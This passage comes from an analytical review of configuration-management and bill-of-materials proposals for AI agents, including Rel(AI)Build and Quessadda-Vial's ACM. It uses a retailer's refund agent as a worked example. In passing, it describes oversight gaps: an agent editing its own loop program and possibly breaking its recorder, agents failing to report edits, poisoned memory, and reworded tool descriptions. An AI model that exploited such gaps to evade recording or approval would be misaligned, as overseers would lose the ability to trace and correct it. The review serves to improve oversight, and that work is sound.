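The software converts an approved definition into the formats of seven coding programs, which enforce it to different degrees. Claude Code rejects tools outside the permitted list and can screen each command before running it. Cursor can also screen commands. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce permissions written in an agent's definition. An agent could therefore be blocked from exceeding an approved limit in one program but only instructed to respect it in another.

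Rel(AI)Build also grades edits to prompts by comparing the words in the old and new versions:

J = distinct words in both versions / distinct words in either version

The software rates an edit as low risk if J is at least 0.80. In the retailer's trial, adding the line "Be firm with customers about late returns" quadrupled wrongful refusals. If the old prompt had 100 distinct words and none of the line's seven words were among them, J would be 100/107, or 0.93, and the software would rate the edit as low risk. Madatha acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the thresholds against behaviour. The hash would still show that the prompt had changed, but an operator shouldn't use J to decide which edits to test.

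Madatha tested the software by converting 237 agent definitions and introducing 45 violations, such as altered files and forbidden commands. The software caught all 45, but Madatha notes that these violations were made for the checks to detect, so the result does not show how effective the checks would be in use.

Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public code repositories to show that such controls were needed. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, 58 per cent had only one commit, though half were no more than about four months old. The survey's main finding is that 10.1 per cent of configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories. Madatha presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread untracked. But about four-fifths of the files behind that percentage were automated build workflows, not instructions for agents, so the rate for agent files alone could be much higher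 or lower.

### Inventories of authority

Another group of proposals extends the bill of materials to cover what an agent may do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) defines a record of an agent's autonomy, tool permissions, memory, credentials, approval requirements and logs. The record also has fields for hashes of prompts and tool descriptions, the two parts of the refund agent that the G7 list doesn't cover.

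Dutta and Moharir built a command-line program that validates these records, scores them for risk and compares versions. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and all 13 fitted the format. They then made 33 changes to the records, such as removing an approval requirement or turning off logging, and the program identified the type of change every time.

This check is useful before a release, but it compares two written records, so it would catch the courier's 9.40 change only if a program had read the live tool description and updated the record. Dutta and Moharir report that their format reveals every risk category that applies to the 13 agents, while ordinary software bills of materials reveal 10.5 per cent. They chose the categories themselves and designed the fields to cover them, so the comparison mainly confirms that older formats lack fields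 for an agent's authority. They don't assume that a bill of materials can prevent attacks by itself.

Chu released a format for an Agent Bill of Materials, an inventory for agents, with a survey of security research. The format comes with a validator and 12 unit tests, which are evidence that the program works but don't show whether the inventory helps anyone. Chu argues in the survey that a control on one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another, so even a perfect list of tools wouldn't expose a poisoned memory file. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, so it would be hard to measure whether any of these proposals protects an agent's memory.

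### Recording everything

If the retailer left every part free to change on Tuesday but kept a complete run record for each conversation, an engineer investigating the toaster refusal could read the exact text the model received. The record would show whether the agent had asked for the shipping date, read the note about small appliances or seen only part of the policy. If the model were still available, the engineer could restore the morning's version of each part in turn and rerun the request.

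The recording program has to be outside the agent's control. The retailer allowed the agent to edit its own loop program, so the agent could accidentally break a recorder inside that program while repairing it. Recording would be safer in a separate program that passes messages between the loop, the model and the tools.

AgentOrchestra, a framework in which a planning agent assigns work to specialised agents, adds version control to this approach. Its version manager tracks changes to tools, environments and agents, and can restore earlier versions. A similar manager for the refund agent would have saved the 16.45 repair as a new version of the loop program, which an engineer could then have reversed. AgentOrchestra is working software, but the main evidence its developers offer is benchmark scores, which measure how well the agents complete tasks, not whether an investigator can reconstruct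 what they did.

Recording a configuration, even perfectly, does not ensure that anyone approved or tested it. Nobody approved the configuration the agent was using when it refused the toaster, and the 8 a.m. tests were run on a different one. The retailer can partly compensate afterwards by comparing refusal rates in conversations with and without a particular note, provided that little else changed at the same time.

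### Agentic Configuration Management

Quessadda-Vial's Agentic Configuration Management (ACM), published in August 2026, combines fixed baselines with records of what happens while an agent runs. Its basic unit is a configuration item with a type, such as agent, prompt, tool, skill, model or policy. The item keeps its identity when its content changes, and each change creates a new revision that nobody can alter. For example, the refund prompt is one item, and `refund-prompt-14` and `refund-prompt-15` are revisions of it.

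A release baseline is an unchangeable set of the exact revisions that make up the whole agent, along with the relationships between them. Quessadda-Vial found that none of the five commercial platforms she compared had this feature. ACM separates its information into four graphs, which are networks of items and links.

| Graph | What it contains | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Revisions and their dependencies | The agent uses `refund-prompt-14` |
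| Evolution | The history of revisions and baselines | `refund-prompt-14` replaced `refund-prompt-13` |
| Assurance | Policies, evidence and the results of checks | Results from the 500 stored requests |
| Runtime | Events in each execution, linked to the revisions behind them | The agent started a sub-agent at 14.10 |

Because the graphs are separate, running the agent can't alter an approved revision. If the agent did something its baseline didn't allow, the event would appear in the runtime graph and the baseline would stay the same.

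Each revision also has five separate states. Its lifecycle state only moves forward, from draft through approval and release to the archive. The others cover its quality, the completeness of its evidence, the impact of other changes on it, and whether it is eligible for use. Because these states are separate, a prompt that nobody has tested is "unassessed" instead of "invalid". ACM calculates eligibility from the other four states, using a rule the operator sets. ACM's design therefore allows a careless operator to make every released revision eligible, whatever its evidence.

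### Working out what a change affects

The most mathematical part of ACM traces the impact of a change through the configuration graph. Each item has one of three impact states, in the order None < Local < Propagated. The changed item starts as Local, and everything else starts as None. The program then repeatedly calculates a new state for every item v:

F(v) = max[start(v), τ(x₁), …, τ(xₖ)]

Here start(v) is the item's starting state, and x₁ to xₖ are the current states of the k items it depends on. The function τ determines how an impact crosses a link, based on the policy for that type of link. Quessadda-Vial lets operators choose τ, within certain conditions. In this example, as in her illustration, every link turns Local or Propagated into Propagated and leaves None unchanged.

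This example uses four items from the refund agent: the tracking tool's description, the policy index, the main agent and the photo sub-agent. The main agent depends on the other three. The sub-agent depends on the main agent for its instructions, so the two form a loop. The following calculation applies when the courier rewords the tool description.

| Round | Tool description | Policy index | Main agent | Sub-agent |
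|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Local | None | None | None |
| 1 | Local | None | Propagated | None |
| 2 | Local | None | Propagated | Propagated |
| 3 | Local | None | Propagated | Propagated |

Round 3 changes nothing, so the calculation stops. The main agent and sub-agent need review, but the policy index does not.

The calculation always stops on a finite graph, even one with loops, because the updates are monotone, meaning that raising an input's state never lowers a result. The first round can't lower any item, since the maximum includes the item's starting state, and by monotonicity no later round can either. Each item can rise at most twice, from None to Local and from Local to Propagated, so four items can rise at most eight times in all. Every round before the last raises at least one item.

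The process can stop at a wrong result, because a loop can have more than one stable result. Suppose nothing has changed and every item should be None. If someone wrongly marked both the main agent and the sub-agent as Propagated, each mark would justify the other, and the formula would leave both false alarms in place. Starting from the correct marks avoids this.

Let M be any stable result that includes the starting marks. The calculation starts at or below M. If one round is at or below M, then by monotonicity the next is at or below F(M), which equals M because M is stable. The calculation therefore never rises above M. Since this is true of every such M, the final result is the least of them, and there can be only one least result. The program can update the items in a different order and reach the same answer, as long as it eventually processes every item whose inputs have changed.

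When the main agent changes, the impact travels to the sub-agent and back. Because of how the states are ordered, the main agent then ends up as Propagated instead of Local. An operator who wants to know where a change began has to keep the initial marks.

The calculation adds little for the refund agent, because almost every part feeds directly into one agent and any change would mark that agent for review. It would be more useful to a company with twenty agents that share an embedding model through several indexes. Even there, a mark means only that something upstream has changed, and the operator would need tests to find out whether behaviour had changed too. ACM also gives every link of the same type the same policy, so an agent's link to a refund tool would be treated the same as its link to a weather tool.

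### The evaluation of ACM

Quessadda-Vial wrote a Python implementation and tested it with three frameworks for building agents. An adapter for each framework converts that framework's description of an agent into ACM's format. LangGraph provides an explicit graph of steps. CrewAI determines some connections only while running, so the adapter has to supply them. OpenAI's Agents SDK lists which agents each agent can hand work to.

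For all three, the adapters captured every node and relationship that Quessadda-Vial had defined as relevant, though they lost some detail. With LangGraph, ACM recorded that a branch existed but not the condition for taking it. If the refund agent sent expensive claims to a person, its ACM record might show both routes but omit the price above which claims went to a person.

She then ran 27 scenarios on each framework, including invalid approvals, missing dependencies and configuration drift. Of these, 24 passed as planned and three passed with documented departures from the plan. During development, two scenarios had exposed mismatches between the specification and the program, and she refined the specification before finishing the tests.

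Nine further tests measured how many items a change affected in a graph of 11. Small and medium changes each affected two items, and a large change affected five. The results were identical across the three frameworks and in five repeated runs. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the converted graphs had equivalent dependencies and the calculation contains no randomness.

In a separate test on 13 items, she changed a shared model, which affected nine of them. A check of only direct dependencies found six, while ACM found all nine. The result shows why indirect dependencies matter, but she had built the graph to contain some, and any program that followed the links to the end would have found the same nine.

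Quessadda-Vial, who works at PwC, designed the model, wrote the implementation and set the expected results. She acknowledges that the same assumptions could have shaped all three. Anyone can check the proof that the calculation stops at a unique least result, so this doesn't weaken it, but it matters much more for the claim that ACM would help a company manage its agents. Her tests included no industrial deployment, no configuration with thousands of items and no measurement of people's time. ACM reduced the number of elements left to inspect by 62 to 85 per cent, but she does not present this as a saving in labour.

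ACM also currently leaves out long-term memory, agents that modify their own way of working, and direct support for the Model Context Protocol. On the retailer's Tuesday, those gaps correspond respectively to the note about small appliances, the agent's repair of its loop program and the courier's reworded tool. ACM does cover sub-agents that start during a run and links each to an approved revision, but the instructions the main agent wrote at 14.10 would be kept only if someone had chosen to store them with the event.

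### Control over behaviour and the need for cooperation

The proposals differ in whether they can stop an agent from doing something, and each depends on people or programs outside its control.

| Proposal | Can it control behaviour? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | Only if the deployment program refuses ineligible revisions | Framework developers, who must expose the agent's structure; the operator, who must write the eligibility rule |
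| Agency Configuration Schema | Yes in principle, by rejecting designs and blocking steps | The operator, who must label tools correctly; the agent, which must report its steps |
| Rel(AI)Build | Partly, by blocking altered definitions and dangerous commands | The makers of coding programs, who must enforce permissions |
| AgentOrchestra's version manager | Mostly after the event, by restoring earlier versions | Developers, who must run their tools and agents inside the framework |
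| AgentRiskBOM | No | The operator, who must keep the record current; suppliers, who must disclose their components |
| Agent Bill of Materials | No | The operator and suppliers, in the same way |

Rel(AI)Build links each requirement to the files that implement it. A particular weakness is that it relies on the coding agent to report which files it changed for each requirement. If the agent doesn't report an edit, Rel(AI)Build can only flag the file at its next check. It can, however, screen a command in Claude Code whether or not the agent reports it.

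None of the proposals solves the hosted-model problem. An ACM revision for `provider-model-3` would contain only the name and whatever the provider had disclosed, like the entry in the retailer's April manifest.
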